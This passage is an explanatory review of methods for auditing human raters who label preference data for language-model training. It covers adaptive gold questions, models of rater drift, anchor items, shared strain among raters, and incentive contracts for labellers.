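| Rajpal | Adaptive | 1214.5 | 6,867 | 87.7% | 23% |
| Rajpal | Fixed | 902.5 | 7,629 | 86.8% | 14% |
| Rajpal | No tests | −62.0 | 8,885 | 84.9% | 0% |
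| LinTag | Adaptive | −439.5 | 1,253 | 79.6% | 69% |
| LinTag | Fixed | −1251.3 | 2,842 | 78.4% | 29% |
| LinTag | No tests | −2320.2 | 3,999 | 76.3% | 0% |

The adaptive program earned 111% more than the fixed rule on LinWiki and 35% more on Rajpal. Both lost on LinTag, but the adaptive program lost only about a third as much. It did more testing overall because it dismissed raters more readily and had to test every replacement.

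The gain was largest on LinWiki because some poor raters there answered many questions, and the fixed rule kept accepting their work once theyıpassed the seven tests. In Rajpal and LinTag, the poorer raters tended to leave on their own after a few questions, so dismissing them saved little. Rajpal's answers were also 84.9% accurate without any tests, which left little to improve. In LinTag, few raters reached 85%, and most of the improvement came from collecting fewer labels. An auditor who collected no labels there would have scored zero, which is better than all three policies did.

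The size of the gain also depends on the penalty for a wrong label. On LinWiki, the adaptive program collected about 118 fewer wrong labels than the fixed rule, but also about 121 fewer right ones. That greatly increases the reward at 5.67 points per error, but if a wrong label only cancelled a right one, the two sets would score about the same. On Rajpal, the program collected 162 fewer wrong labels and about 600 fewer right ones, which increases the reward only if the penalty is nearly four points or more. So "111% more reward" doesn't mean twice as many good labels. These figures don't show that the program would lose to the fixed rule under a lower penalty, because it would then have selected a more lenient policy.

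### The missing test of drift

The Mechanical Turk data had no timestamps, so Bragg and colleagues shuffled each rater's answers into a random order. They fixed the program's lapse rate at zero because shuffling removes any trend over time. Suppose a rater was right 90% of the time for 50 questions and then guessed for 50 more. After shuffling, the rater appears to have a steady accuracy of 70%, and seven tests at the start sample both careful and careless work, whereas in the original order they would have sampled only careful work.

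The results on real answers are therefore evidence that adaptive testing is better at screening raters, but they don't measure how well it detects drift. The evidence on drift comes entirely from the simulations, where the researchers decided how raters lapse. Bragg's 2018 dissertation repeats the experiments but doesn't replay real answers in their original order.

A proper test would need timestamped records from raters who stayed long enough to change, and a reliable way to grade their ordinary work. An auditor could then run the adaptive program, the CUSUM and a fixed rule on the same records and count how many careless labels each accepted before raising an alarm. Grading is the hard part for preference labels. Experts could grade the clear comparisons, but the unclear ones would need repeats planned while the raters were still working.

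### Showing raters their mistakes

Researchers at Amazon did track the quality of raters' work in the order they did it, although they also changed what raters saw. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to draw a box around every face in 140 pictures, each containing one to 14 faces. All the raters had already qualified for such work, and each version of the task went to a separate group.

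In most versions, some pictures were visible gold questions. As soon as the rater submitted one, a screen showed the faces they had missed, any boxes that matched no face, and the correct boxes beside their own. The researchers scored each box by the area it shared with the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered. A perfect match scored 100 and a missed face scored 0.

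| Version | When raters met visible gold | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No visible gold | Never | 73.7 |
| Upfront | A fixed number at the start | 75.5 |
| Regular | One task in five | 75.5 |
| Front-loaded | Often at first, then one task in 20 | 75.7 |
| Regular, with a bonus | One task in five | 74.7 |
| Front-loaded, with graded consequences | As above, with retests after a failure | 79.3 |

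The front-loaded version followed the Fibonacci sequence for the first 50 tasks, placing tests at tasks 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, then tested one task in 20. It used 11 tests over 100 tasks, compared with 20 for the regular version. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, as summarised by Hettiachchi and colleagues, gives a rule of thumb that produces a similar number. It sets the number of control questions at the square root of the number of labels a rater provides, which means 10 tests for 100 labels and 32 for 1,000. This rule suits an auditor who wants to measure a steady level of reliability, but it makes tests rarer the longer a rater stays, when a lapse has had the most time to occur.

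The upfront, regular and front-loaded versions had average scores too close to separate. But quality fell as raters did more tasks when there was no visible gold or when it came only at the start, and held steady when the tests continued. This is some evidence that testing only at the start isn't enough, but it isn't conclusive because many raters left the visible-gold versions after a few tasks. If the weaker ones left, the average could have held steady even though individual raters were getting worse.

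The last version combined several changes. Raters who failed a visible gold question got another as their next task, and this continued until they passed one or were blocked for failing three in a row with a low average. A banner showed each rater's running accuracy and current tier, and higher tiers earned bonuses. In the earlier versions, raters received only a warning about losing future work or the offer of a bonus, and the results for these two incentives did not differ significantly.

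The combined version scored 5.6 points above the one without visible gold and 3.6 above the plain front-loaded one. Hettiachchi and colleagues attribute the improvement more to clearer feedback and consequences than to the timing of the tests. The gains were mostly in pictures with many faces, which take the most effort. Some of the improvement may have come from blocking the worst raters. Because all the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't separate the effect of adaptive retesting from that of the banner, the bonuses or the blocks.

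The smaller differences in the table also call for caution, because only 24 people worked on the version without visible gold and the significance tests counted pieces of work rather than people. A few unusually careful raters in one group could produce a gap of two points. Hettiachchi and colleagues also tried paying by the number of faces, adding bonuses afterwards, splitting pictures into smaller tasks, and having raters improve one another's work. All of these did worse than the ordinary version, with scores between 55.6 and 71.7.

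### Measuring raters and teaching them

Unlike hidden tests, visible ones correct and warn raters as well as measure them. This makes them useful for improving work but complicates measurement, because a rater who has just seen a mistake may read carefully for the next few comparisons and then relax. Bragg and colleagues' model omits this effect, so the auditor would have to add an estimate of how long it lasts.

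Platforms offer both hidden tests and tests that reveal the answer afterward. In *Complete tasks in the UHRS platform*, CrowdGen tells raters that blind test questions appear among their ordinary tasks and that a low score can lead to a temporary or permanent block. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes a setting that hides the answer to a test question, so raters don't learn that it was a test. Without this setting, they see the correct answer and the reason for it. Customers can choose the setting for each question, so an auditor could use some questions to teach raters and others to measure them.

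Visible tests also let raters object. On Appen, they can contest a question they think is unfair. If the customer then corrects or disables it, Appen recalculates the scores, and raters who lost access because of the question can return to work. Raters can't contest a test they don't know they took, so an auditor who relies on hidden questions has to find the faulty ones without their help.

The main danger of visible gold for preference labels is that raters learn to share the auditor's taste. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which the choice of training examples biased raters' answers. For subjective questions, Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* suggests accepting more than one answer, such as both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" for the mood of a tweet. That doesn't help with a choice between two wedding toasts, because every rater would pass a test that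 accepts both. Visible gold is better suited to comparisons that the guidelines settle, such as those covered by a new rule on emojis.

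## What do these methods assume stays constant, and does it?

The 2016 decision model allows a diligent rater to become careless at any time, but the chance of a lapse is the same after every question, for every rater, throughout a project. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity, meaning that the process that produces the labels, or the rule by which it changes, stays the same over time. A weather model in which a wet day follows a dry one 20% of the time has the same limitation. It allows for daily changes in the weather, but its forecasts will become inaccurate if the climate changes.

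Auditing methods rely on six assumptions of this kind, though few methods make all of them.

| Assumption | How it can fail | What the auditor then gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's accuracy is fixed | A rater slowly gets worse | Keeps poor recent labels because the average still looks good |
| The chance of lapsing is constant | Raters lapse mostly at the end of a session | Tests too much early on and too little later |
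| Raters don't recover or learn | A tired rater gets some sleep | Dismisses someone who is working well again |
| All raters lapse at the same rate | Some people hardly ever lapse | Spends probes on steady raters that others need more |
| Items stay comparable | The two responses in a pair become more alike | Blames raters for harder questions |
| Gold answers stay right | The developer changes a rule | Penalises raters who follow the new rule |

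### When raters change in unexpected ways

A fixed batch of probes and Wald's test both assume that accuracy stays constant, so a good average can hide a slow decline as easily as a sudden lapse. If a rater's accuracy falls steadily from 95% to 75% over 1,000 comparisons, the average still meets an 80% requirement, although the last 250 labels are only 77.5% accurate. A CUSUM allows for a change, but its usual form assumes a single drop between two accuracies that the auditor specifies.

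Assuming that a rater's chance of lapsing is constant can also mislead an auditor. Suppose a rater works in sessions of 100 comparisons, with a 0.2% chance of lapsing at each of the first 80 and a 4.2% chance at each of the last 20. The average is 1%, the rate that Bragg and colleagues used in most of their simulations. Suppose also that this rater is skilled, was diligent ten comparisons ago, and has just failed a gold question. The chance that they have lapsed is 9% early in the session and 73% near the end. A model with a constant rate of 1% gives 35% both times, so the auditor would be too suspicious early on and too trusting near the end.

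Bragg and colleagues left improvement out of their model because most crowd work gave raters no feedback after an initial tutorial. That reason no longer applies if the auditor uses visible gold questions, and a rater can also recover by resting. Suppose a diligent rater has a 1% chance of lapsing at each comparison and a lapsed one has a 5% chance of recovering. After 50 untested comparisons, a rater who started out diligent has a 16% chance of being careless. If lapses were assumed to be permanent, the calculated chance would be 39%, which was high enough in the earlier worked example to stop taking the rater's labels.

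Differences between raters cause a subtler error. Suppose half of all raters never lapse and the other half lapse at a rate of 2% per comparison, which again averages 1%. After 100 comparisons, only 13% of the unsteady raters are still diligent. Most of the remaining diligent raters are therefore steady, and the average chance that a diligent rater lapses at the next comparison is 0.23%. No individual's rate has changed, but a model with a fixed rate of 1% now overestimates that chance more than fourfold. The auditor can't easily fix this by estimating a rate for each person, because a rater whose lapses are permanent lapses at most once. Estimating a rate for each group of raters with similar experience or type of work would be more practical.

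### Three models of changing accuracy

Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, let each rater's accuracy wander. Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, give the equation as

x_t = x_{t−1} + ε_t

Here x_t is the rater's hidden reliability at step t, and ε_t is a random change up or down. Donmez and colleagues estimate x_t with a particle filter, a program that keeps many weighted guesses about the rater's accuracy. Suppose there are three guesses, 90%, 70% and 50%, with equal weights, so the estimate is 70%. The rater then gives a wrong answer, which has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 under the three guesses. The program changes their weights to 11%, 33% and 56%, and the estimate falls to 61%. It then moves each guess slightly at random, to allow for drift before the next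 answer.

Donmez and colleagues report that the method tracked true accuracy quite well without any gold labels, and that it predicted the right answers significantly better than a majority vote of all raters on every item. Without gold labels, though, each rater has to be judged against other raters' answers, so several people must label the same items. Jung and colleagues point out that the tests relied entirely on simulation.

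The model also needs a value for the typical size of the random steps, and it assumes that this size never changes. If a typical step is half a percentage point, accuracy usually moves about 5 points in 100 steps. If a rater's accuracy suddenly dropped 40 points, the wrong answers would look like a run of bad luck until many had accumulated.

Jung and colleagues use a more general equation:

x_t = c + φx_{t−1} + ε_t

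P(label t is right) = sigmoid(x_t)

The number φ determines how much the quality of one label carries over to the next, and c pushes quality up or down at every step. Setting φ to 1 and c to 0 gives back the earlier equation. Jung and colleagues illustrate the difference with two raters who each get five labels out of ten right. Alice alternates between right and wrong, while Bob gets the first four wrong and the last four right. Their averages are identical, but a φ of −0.9 fits Alice, because x then changes sign at almost every step. For Bob, φ is 0.9 and c is 0.1. If x starts at −1, it rises to −0.8 and then −0.62, and his chance of being right rises from 27% to 31% and then 35%. (The paper gives −0.5 for the first step, but the equation gives −0.8.)

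When φ lies between −1 and 1, x keeps returning to c/(1 − φ). For Bob this is 1, which means an accuracy of 73%. The model therefore allows quality to fluctuate, but only around a fixed level. Suppose a rater with a φ of 0.8 and a c of 0.44, whose long-run accuracy is 90%, starts guessing. Then x falls to 0, and the model predicts that accuracy will recover to 88% within ten labels. That may be right if a phone call distracted the rater, but it's wrong if the rater has stopped reading for good. Bragg and colleagues' model has the opposite problem, because it treats the phone call as the end of the rater's useful work.

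Jung and colleagues tested the model on 63 crowd raters who had judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. The model was trained on each rater's first ten labels and then predicted, one label at a time, whether the next would be right. For most raters, it beat a prediction based on their accuracy so far. When the model was allowed to skip the most uncertain cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 82%, while the simpler method hardly improved.

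These predictions required a known answer for every label, which an auditor of preference labels doesn't have. Jung and Lease, in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, call the need for expert gold labels a fundamental challenge, and explore using a limited number of them for either initial training or periodic updates. But if φ is 0.8 and only every tenth comparison is a probe with a known answer, the correlation in x between consecutive probes is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, so most short-term variation would come and go between probes. With a φ of 0.99 the correlation is 0.90, so occasional probes can still track slow drift.

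In both models, the rater's quality changes without any stated cause. Yin and Chen (2015), in *Bonus or Not?*, make the chance of change depend on pay. Their hidden Markov model has two sets of probabilities:

- P(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_t) is the chance that the rater is in hidden state z_t, given the previous state and the input a_t.
- P(x_t | z_t, a_t) is the chance of good or poor work, x_t, given the current state and the same input.

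The input is whether the task carries a bonus. Yin and Chen don't name the hidden states, but high and low effort are a natural interpretation. Suppose that without a bonus, a rater in the high state has a 5% chance of dropping to the low state from one task to the next, and a rater in the low state has a 10% chance of returning. In the long run, raters would spend a third of their tasks in the low state. If bonuses changed these chances to 2% and 30%, that share would fall to about 6%.

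To learn the real probabilities, Yin and Chen had 50 people on Mechanical Turk look for a given word in nine grids of letters. The word appeared 11 times in each grid, and about one grid in five came with a five-cent bonus for finding it at least nine times. A model with two hidden states fitted best. In a second experiment, three programs used this model to decide when to offer bonuses. The best one produced 27% more value for the employer, after paying the bonuses, than never offering any. The other two gained 13% and 3%, but neither gain was statistically significant.

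An auditor could use hours worked as the input instead of bonuses, so that the chance of a lapse rises towards the end of a session. This would require records of many raters' sessions, including graded work at different hours, and the relationship between hours and lapses would have to stay the same. To protect their own version of this assumption, Yin and Chen ran their second experiment exactly two weeks after the first, at around the same time of day and with people from the same pool. A developer whose project lasts a year, with new suppliers and changing pay, would have to keep re-estimating the probabilities. *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions* (Yin and Chen, 2016) treats learning and boredom as further reasons for quality to change during a session.

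### When the questions change

These methods treat a change in a rater's results as a change in the rater, which assumes that the comparisons stay equally difficult. They may not, because the developer keeps improving the model that writes the responses. Early in training, one response in a pair may be clearly bad, while later both may be good. If the gap between their reward scores shrinks from 2 to 1, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the share of careful raters who choose the better one will fall from 88% to 73%. A rater who agrees with the majority 88% of the time in January and 73% in June may have been equally careful in both months.

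Comparing raters with an expert has the same problem. If the expert's preferences follow the same percentages, a careful rater agrees with the expert 79% of the time in January and 61% in June. An auditor who used January's figures to interpret June's results would conclude that the rater was careful on only 37% of comparisons in June.

In the model with a commitment parameter, the probability that a rater chooses the better response depends only on the product of the rater's commitment and the reward gap. A fully committed rater facing a gap of 1 and a half-committed rater facing a gap of 2 therefore both choose the better response 73% of the time. More labels of the same kind can't separate the effect of commitment from that of the gap, so the auditor needs independent evidence about either commitment or the gap.

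Task assignment can create a similar illusion. If a developer sends its hardest comparisons to the raters with the best records, those raters will agree with their colleagues less often and may appear to be getting worse.

Gold questions can also go out of date. Suppose a new guideline reverses the right answer to one gold question in ten, but nobody updates the answer key. A careful rater who used to pass 99% of gold questions now passes 89%, while a rater who never read the new guideline keeps passing as before. With the CUSUM threshold used earlier, a detector designed for a fall from 99% to 50% would raise a false alarm on the careful rater about every 45 probes instead of every 1,000 or more.

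### Anchor items

The auditor can hold the questions constant with anchor items, which are the same comparisons given to raters at different times. If raters do as well on the anchors in June as in January but agree less on new comparisons, the new comparisons have probably become harder. Looking at several raters at once helps separate other causes.

| Results on anchor items | Results on new comparisons | Most likely cause |
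|---|---|---|
| One rater gets worse, others stay steady | The same rater gets worse | The rater has changed |
| All raters stay steady | All raters agree less | The comparisons are closer than before |
| Raters change their answers only where a new rule applies, from the day it took effect | The same change appears | The guidelines have changed |
| Many raters shift together, with no new rule | Many raters shift in the same direction | Something is affecting the raters as a group |

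To use this table, the auditor needs some anchors that a new rule covers and some that it doesn't. The auditor should also check that the expected answers are still right, since an outdated answer key would make all the raters seem to get worse at once.

Suppose one rater's pass rate on anchors falls from 88% to 76% between January and June, while the average of 100 colleagues falls from 88% to 84%. Four points of the rater's 12-point fall are common to the group, and eight are the rater's own. But with 50 anchors per person in each month, the standard error of the rater's fall is 7.6 points, so it could be bad luck. The standard error of the group's fall is only 0.7 points if raters make mistakes independently. Anchors are therefore much better at revealing a change in the whole workforce than in one person. To detect a change in one person, the auditor would need several hundred anchors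 or a faster method such as a CUSUM.

A rater who sees the same anchor twice may remember it. To avoid this, the auditor can prepare two sets of anchors and divide the raters at random into two groups. One group gets the first set in January and the second in June, and the other group gets them in the opposite order. If one set is harder, the difference cancels out when the auditor averages the two groups. Items also become easier to recognise as anchors as they age, because responses from last year's model may look dated next to this year's.

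### Evidence of drift in exam marking and crowd work

Exam boards have similar problems, since a marker who becomes stricter during the week treats some students unfairly. Many boards use an equivalent of gold questions. Senior examiners agree marks for some essays, which the board then hides in each marker's queue. When many markers get the same essays on different days, those essays also serve as anchors.

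Researchers often analyse the scores with a many-facet Rasch model, which separates the influences on a mark:

ln(chance of mark k / chance of mark k − 1) = student's ability − difficulty of the task − marker's severity − difficulty of reaching mark k

To look for drift, these methods estimate each marker's severity separately for different days. This only works if the markers have enough students or essays in common. Otherwise, low marks could come from either a stricter marker or a weaker batch of students.

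In *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, Congdon and McQueen (2000) applied such a model to 16 markers who scored the writing of 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days. The markers scored the first day's work again at the end. Ten of the 16 differed significantly in severity between the first day and the last. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) studied the marking of an American exam in English literature and found that some markers' accuracy changed significantly as the marking went on, while others began to use the marking scale differently.

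These studies provide direct evidence that trained people can drift within days, even with detailed marking instructions. But a change in severity matters less for preference labels, because a rater who becomes harsher and takes the same amount off both responses will still choose the same one. Severity matters if the developer uses the raw scores, such as the one-to-seven ratings on Project Lily, or compares scores that a rater gave on different days. For pairwise choices, a growing preference for long answers or for the response on the left would be more damaging, because it favours one response over the other.

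Some evidence from crowd work suggests that accuracy can be quite stable. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2017) reports that workers' performance was consistent enough to predict their long-term accuracy from their first five tasks. Workers above the required standard kept performing at their usual level, and those below it tended to leave. However, Jung and colleagues show one rater whose accuracy declined and another whose accuracy improved. These are two selected examples, so they show that accuracy can change but not how often it does.

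The two findings are compatible if most raters are steady and a minority change. An auditor would then learn a lot about a new rater from the first few tasks, but would still need later probes to detect the raters who change. Five pass-or-fail probes would be too few even to assess a new rater, because the accuracy estimate for a rater who is right 90% of the time would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. Neither study measured preference raters, who may work for months on material that changes as the model improves.

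### When many raters shift together

Methods that compare raters with one another usually assume that the raters' errors are independent. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that people with similar training may respond alike, and describes models that group such people. But if an entire workforce shifts in the same direction, there may be no unaffected group to compare it with.

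*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters' preferences could shift when they work under sustained strain. Suppose a user writes that they haven't been able to stop crying since their father died. Response A offers several paragraphs of comfort, while B offers a little comfort and suggests a bereavement group. A rater who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might prefer responses like A more often than they would after a holiday, even though they are trying hard and aren't guessing.

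To describe this, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the rater's state, s:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = sigmoid(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

In a simpler version, strain changes the chance of choosing A by an amount δ, and a fraction f of the labels come from raters under strain. If p₀ is the share who would choose A without strain, the share in the data becomes

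p₀ + fδ

(This δ is unrelated to the one in the formula for repeated comparisons.) In one of their illustrations, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, so the data shift by three percentage points. Collecting more labels won't remove the shift if the fraction of strained raters stays the same. If the share of labels preferring A to B rises from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits this change raises A's score relative to B's by 0.12.

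Training the language model can enlarge this small difference. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point. In the idealised version of this training, A's odds relative to B's grow by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The odds rise by 13% when λ is 1 and more than triple when λ is 0.1. Real training may not reach this optimum, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk leave open how large the effect is in practice.

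Agreement checks can't reveal a shift that all raters share, and the shift may even increase agreement. Suppose 60% of rested raters would choose A, and strain raises this to 75% across the workforce. Two raters would then agree 62.5% of the time instead of 52%, which looks like better work. Repeating comparisons wouldn't reveal the shift if raters were under similar strain both times. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same project wouldn't reveal it either, because those labels contain the same shift. Anchor items from before the strain began could reveal it if the auditor looks at the group's average instead of subtracting it to find individual drift.

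Shared conditions also reduce how much an auditor can learn from a large workforce. If raters work in clusters of n people, and ρ is the correlation between raters in the same cluster, the effective number of independent raters is

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a correlation ρ of 0.1, the workforce provides only as much information as 48 independent raters. Correlation makes the average shift harder to measure, though no larger. It would also raise the standard error of the group's change in the anchor example above 0.7 points. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 for illustration, and nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

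All of this is a hypothesis and a plan for an audit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they present no evidence that strain has changed anyone's preference labels. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers repeatedly see violent or abusive material. Some preference raters may also do such work, or encounter distressing conversations in their own, but public sources rarely show how often. The direction of the effect is also a guess, based on psychological research. Strained raters might instead become impatient with emotional replies and favour B.

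The proposed audit starts with model outputs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that affected models would offer quick, unconditional validation and delay practical suggestions, mainly in response to distress. In a pilot, they plan to measure these features in three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, using five responses to each of 200 prompts. The pilot would test whether the measurements are reliable, but it couldn't test the effect of strain on raters. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used to train one version. An emotional style in the outputs could also come from the developer's deliberate choices or from other training data.

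Rater records would provide a more direct test of whether strain changes preferences. If strain carries over from safety labelling, a rater's preferences should change after doing that work. If it comes from distressing preference tasks, the rater's preferences should change within a session as the share of such tasks rises. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable after the auditor controlled for topic, model version and guideline changes.

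Records alone can mislead, because raters who take on distressing work may differ from those who avoid it. A developer could instead choose at random which raters get a week away from distressing material, then give everyone the same anchor items. The developer would need about 170 independent judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference, and more if raters in the same group influence or resemble one another. Detecting the resulting three-point shift in the overall data would take about 4,400 judgements from each period. Public datasets rarely record what raters worked on earlier in the day, so developers and their suppliers are best placed to run such a test.

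## What happens when raters adjust to being tested?

In the 2016 decision model, diligent raters lapse by chance, at the same rate whether the auditor tests them often or never. Paid raters will probably change their behaviour in response to testing. A strategic rater weighs pay against effort and takes only as much care as the audit makes worthwhile. Such a rater isn't trying to produce bad labels, but would rather guess than read two long responses if the pay is the same.

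### When careful work pays

Suppose a rater can either read both responses or guess, and guessing saves effort that the rater values at $0.20. The rater can't tell whether the comparison is a probe. If it isn't, guessing costs nothing. If it is, guessing makes failure more likely, and failure costs the rater money. Careful work is the better choice when

probe rate × added chance of failing × loss on failing ≥ effort saved per label

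If 10% of comparisons are probes and guessing lowers accuracy on them from 90% to 50%, a rater who guesses is 40 percentage points more likely to fail each probe. The condition becomes 0.1 × 0.4 × loss ≥ $0.20, so the loss must be at least $5. With half as many probes, the loss would have to be at least $10.

The table applies the condition to the probes from earlier sections, again assuming that 10% of comparisons are probes and $0.20 of effort. The last column shows the average amount a careful rater would lose per comparison by failing probes through bad luck or unusual taste.

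| Probe | Careful rater passes | Guessing rater passes | Smallest loss that deters guessing | Careful rater's average loss per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold question | 99% | 50% | $4.08 | $0.004 |
| Repeated comparison | 95% | 50% | $4.44 | $0.02 |
| Match with expert, opinion split 90–10 | 82% | 50% | $6.25 | $0.11 |
| Match with expert, opinion split 60–40 | 52% | 50% | $100 | $4.80 |

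An auditor could in theory deter guessing on close calls with a $100 penalty for each failed probe, but careful raters would fail almost as often as guessers and would soon quit. More frequent probes would allow a smaller penalty, but careful raters would pay it more often, so their average loss would stay the same.

Employers can rarely fine raters, so a rater who fails a test usually loses a bonus or future work, and sometimes almost nothing. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) describes hiring 41 crowd workers to judge whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of them for inattention and poor quality but had to pay all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students. The crowd workers may not have known they would be paid regardless, but withholding payment was clearly not part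 of the deterrent.

The threat of dismissal weakens as the rater runs out of expected work. Suppose a job pays $3 an hour more than the rater's next best option, and the rater does six comparisons an hour. Each remaining comparison is then worth an extra $0.50, so being dismissed with 200 left would cost the rater $100. If failing a probe raises the chance of dismissal by five percentage points, each failure costs the rater $5 on average. With ten comparisons left, a failure would have to lead to certain dismissal to carry the same $5 penalty, and with fewer left, even certain dismissal would cost less than that. A bonus that depends on the last stretch of work can make up the difference. Dismissal is also a weaker threat to someone who can return under another name, as some of Scale's contractors did.

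The condition also assumes that raters can't recognise probes. If they recognise half of them and answer those carefully, the probe rate for the remaining work falls to 5% and the necessary loss doubles. Gold questions therefore need to resemble ordinary comparisons.

### How a pass mark affects effort

The deterrence condition treats each comparison separately, but companies often pay for results over a whole batch. Liu and colleagues study such pay in *How Humans Help LLMs* with a principal-agent model, which economists use for an employer (the principal) who can't see how hard an employee (the agent) is working. It has three steps:

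1. The company announces a contract, which is a rule for turning the results of n probes into pay.
2. The rater, who knows the rule, chooses η, the share of comparisons to judge carefully.
3. The company sees the probe results and pays accordingly.

The two sides want to maximise

- rater: G(pay) − E(η)
- company: μ(η) − pay

G(pay) is how much the rater values the money. It rises more slowly as pay increases, so the rater is risk-averse and would prefer a certain $100 to an even chance of nothing or $200. E(η) is how much the effort burdens the rater, and μ(η) is the value of careful labels to the company. If the company could see η directly, it would pay a fixed sum for the best level of effort. Liu and colleagues measure how far the company falls short of that ideal when it can judge effort only from n probes.

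Under a pass-or-fail contract, the company pays a base salary plus a bonus if the rater passes enough probes. Suppose the bonus is $100, the pass mark is 85%, and each extra percentage point of accuracy near that level takes effort the rater values at $2. A rater just above the mark has a strong incentive to improve, because one more point makes the bonus much more likely. A rater far above it gains little from extra effort, because the bonus is already almost certain. This rater lets accuracy slip until losing one more point would reduce the expected bonus by $2, the value of the effort saved.

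With more probes, the rater can move closer to the pass mark because luck affects the measured score less. The table uses a normal approximation, with standard errors of 3 points for 100 probes, 1.5 for 400 and 0.75 for 1,600.

| Probes | Accuracy the rater chooses | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance if accuracy had stayed at 90.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 400 | 88.4% | 1.1% | 0.005% |
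| 1,600 | 86.9% | 0.5% | Practically zero |

The company can restore the accuracy it wants by raising the pass mark. With 400 probes, a mark of about 87.4% would bring the rater back to 90.8% accuracy. But the rater would still have a 1.1% chance of missing the bonus through bad luck, and a risk-averse rater would want higher pay to accept that risk. Liu and colleagues prove that the company's shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of probes. Their paper on golden questions extends this rate to a broad class of tests based on maximum likelihood, a standard way of estimating effort from probe results.

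Linear pay does better than a pass mark as the number of probes grows. If the company pays $2 for each percentage point of measured accuracy, an extra point is worth the same to a rater at 80% as to one at 95%. The rater in the example would choose 90.8% accuracy with any number of probes. Pay would vary less, with a standard deviation of $6 instead of $16 for 100 probes, and $3 instead of $11 for 400. The cost of compensating a rater for small risks is roughly proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the shortfall shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of probes. Starting from 100 probes, the company needs 200 to halve the shortfall under linear pay and about 320 under a pass mark. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate.

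Better probes help in the same way as more probes. If c is the coefficient that links diligence to the pass rate, each result carries information about effort equal to

c² / (1 − c²η²)

With a desired η of 0.9, this is 2.36 for repeats with a c of 0.9 and 0.61 for expert checks with a c of 0.64. Under linear pay, one such repeat is therefore worth nearly four expert checks.

### When effort comes in steps

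A pass mark works far better if raters can choose only between a few fixed levels of effort. Frick and colleagues (2023), whose result Liu and colleagues contrast with their own, showed that in this case the shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of probes and that pass-or-fail contracts achieve the best possible rate.

Suppose a rater can work at either 70% or 90% accuracy and earns a bonus for scoring at least 80% on the probes. With only these two levels, the rater can't save effort by dropping to 83%. Working at 90% makes the bonus almost certain, because the rater would miss the mark less than once in 1,000 times with 100 probes and less than once in 100,000 times with 200.

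Liu and colleagues consider continuous effort more realistic for labelling. A rater may well only be able to read or guess on a single comparison, but over 1,000 comparisons they can read 900, 880 or 863. The exponential rate would therefore be a poor guide unless something forces raters to work the same way throughout a batch.

Both types of pay also assume that the probe results are independent, that pay has upper and lower limits, and that the company knows the rater's preferences well enough to predict the response to a contract. The rater's attitude to risk is crucial too. A rater who cared only about average pay would work just as hard for a single probe that paid $200 more for a pass than for a failure, because each extra percentage point of accuracy would still add $2 on average. Under linear pay, the company would then lose nothing by using only one probe, but few people would want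 to work on those terms.

The most restrictive assumption is that the rater chooses effort once, before starting. If the bonus requires passing 85 of 100 visible gold questions, a rater who has already passed 85 knows they have earned it, and one who has failed 16 knows they no longer can. Neither has any reason to read the remaining comparisons carefully. Linear pay avoids this problem because the next gold question is always worth the same amount.

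Liu and colleagues illustrate these results with calculations that use formulas they chose for effort, money and the value of labels. Their Prolific experiment offered everyone the same pass-or-fail bonus, so it can't show whether linear pay would have produced better preference labels.

### Random or scheduled tests

Besides setting the stakes in a contract, the auditor must decide when to test raters. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, studied when a regulator should inspect a firm. The firm's quality is either high or low, and its effort makes high quality more likely to appear and to last. Only a costly inspection reveals the quality. The model has no fines or bonuses, but the firm wants good results because it earns more when the public thinks well of it.

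Effort today helps the firm only if the quality it creates lasts until the next inspection, so a distant inspection motivates less than one due tomorrow. The firm keeps making a full effort if, at every moment,

average of e^(−(r + λ)T) ≥ q

Here T is the time until the next inspection, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, and λ is the speed at which quality changes. The threshold q rises with the cost of effort.

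Suppose r + λ is 0.1 per day and q is 0.5. With scheduled inspections, the firm has the least incentive to make an effort just after an inspection, when the next is furthest away. To keep it working even then, the regulator must inspect at least every 6.9 days, which gives the firm far more incentive than it needs as the next inspection approaches. With random inspections, the chance of an inspection tomorrow doesn't depend on when the last one was, so the incentive stays constant. The required daily rate is (r + λ) × q/(1 − q) = 0.1, or one inspection every ten days on average, which is about 30% fewer inspections than the schedule requires.

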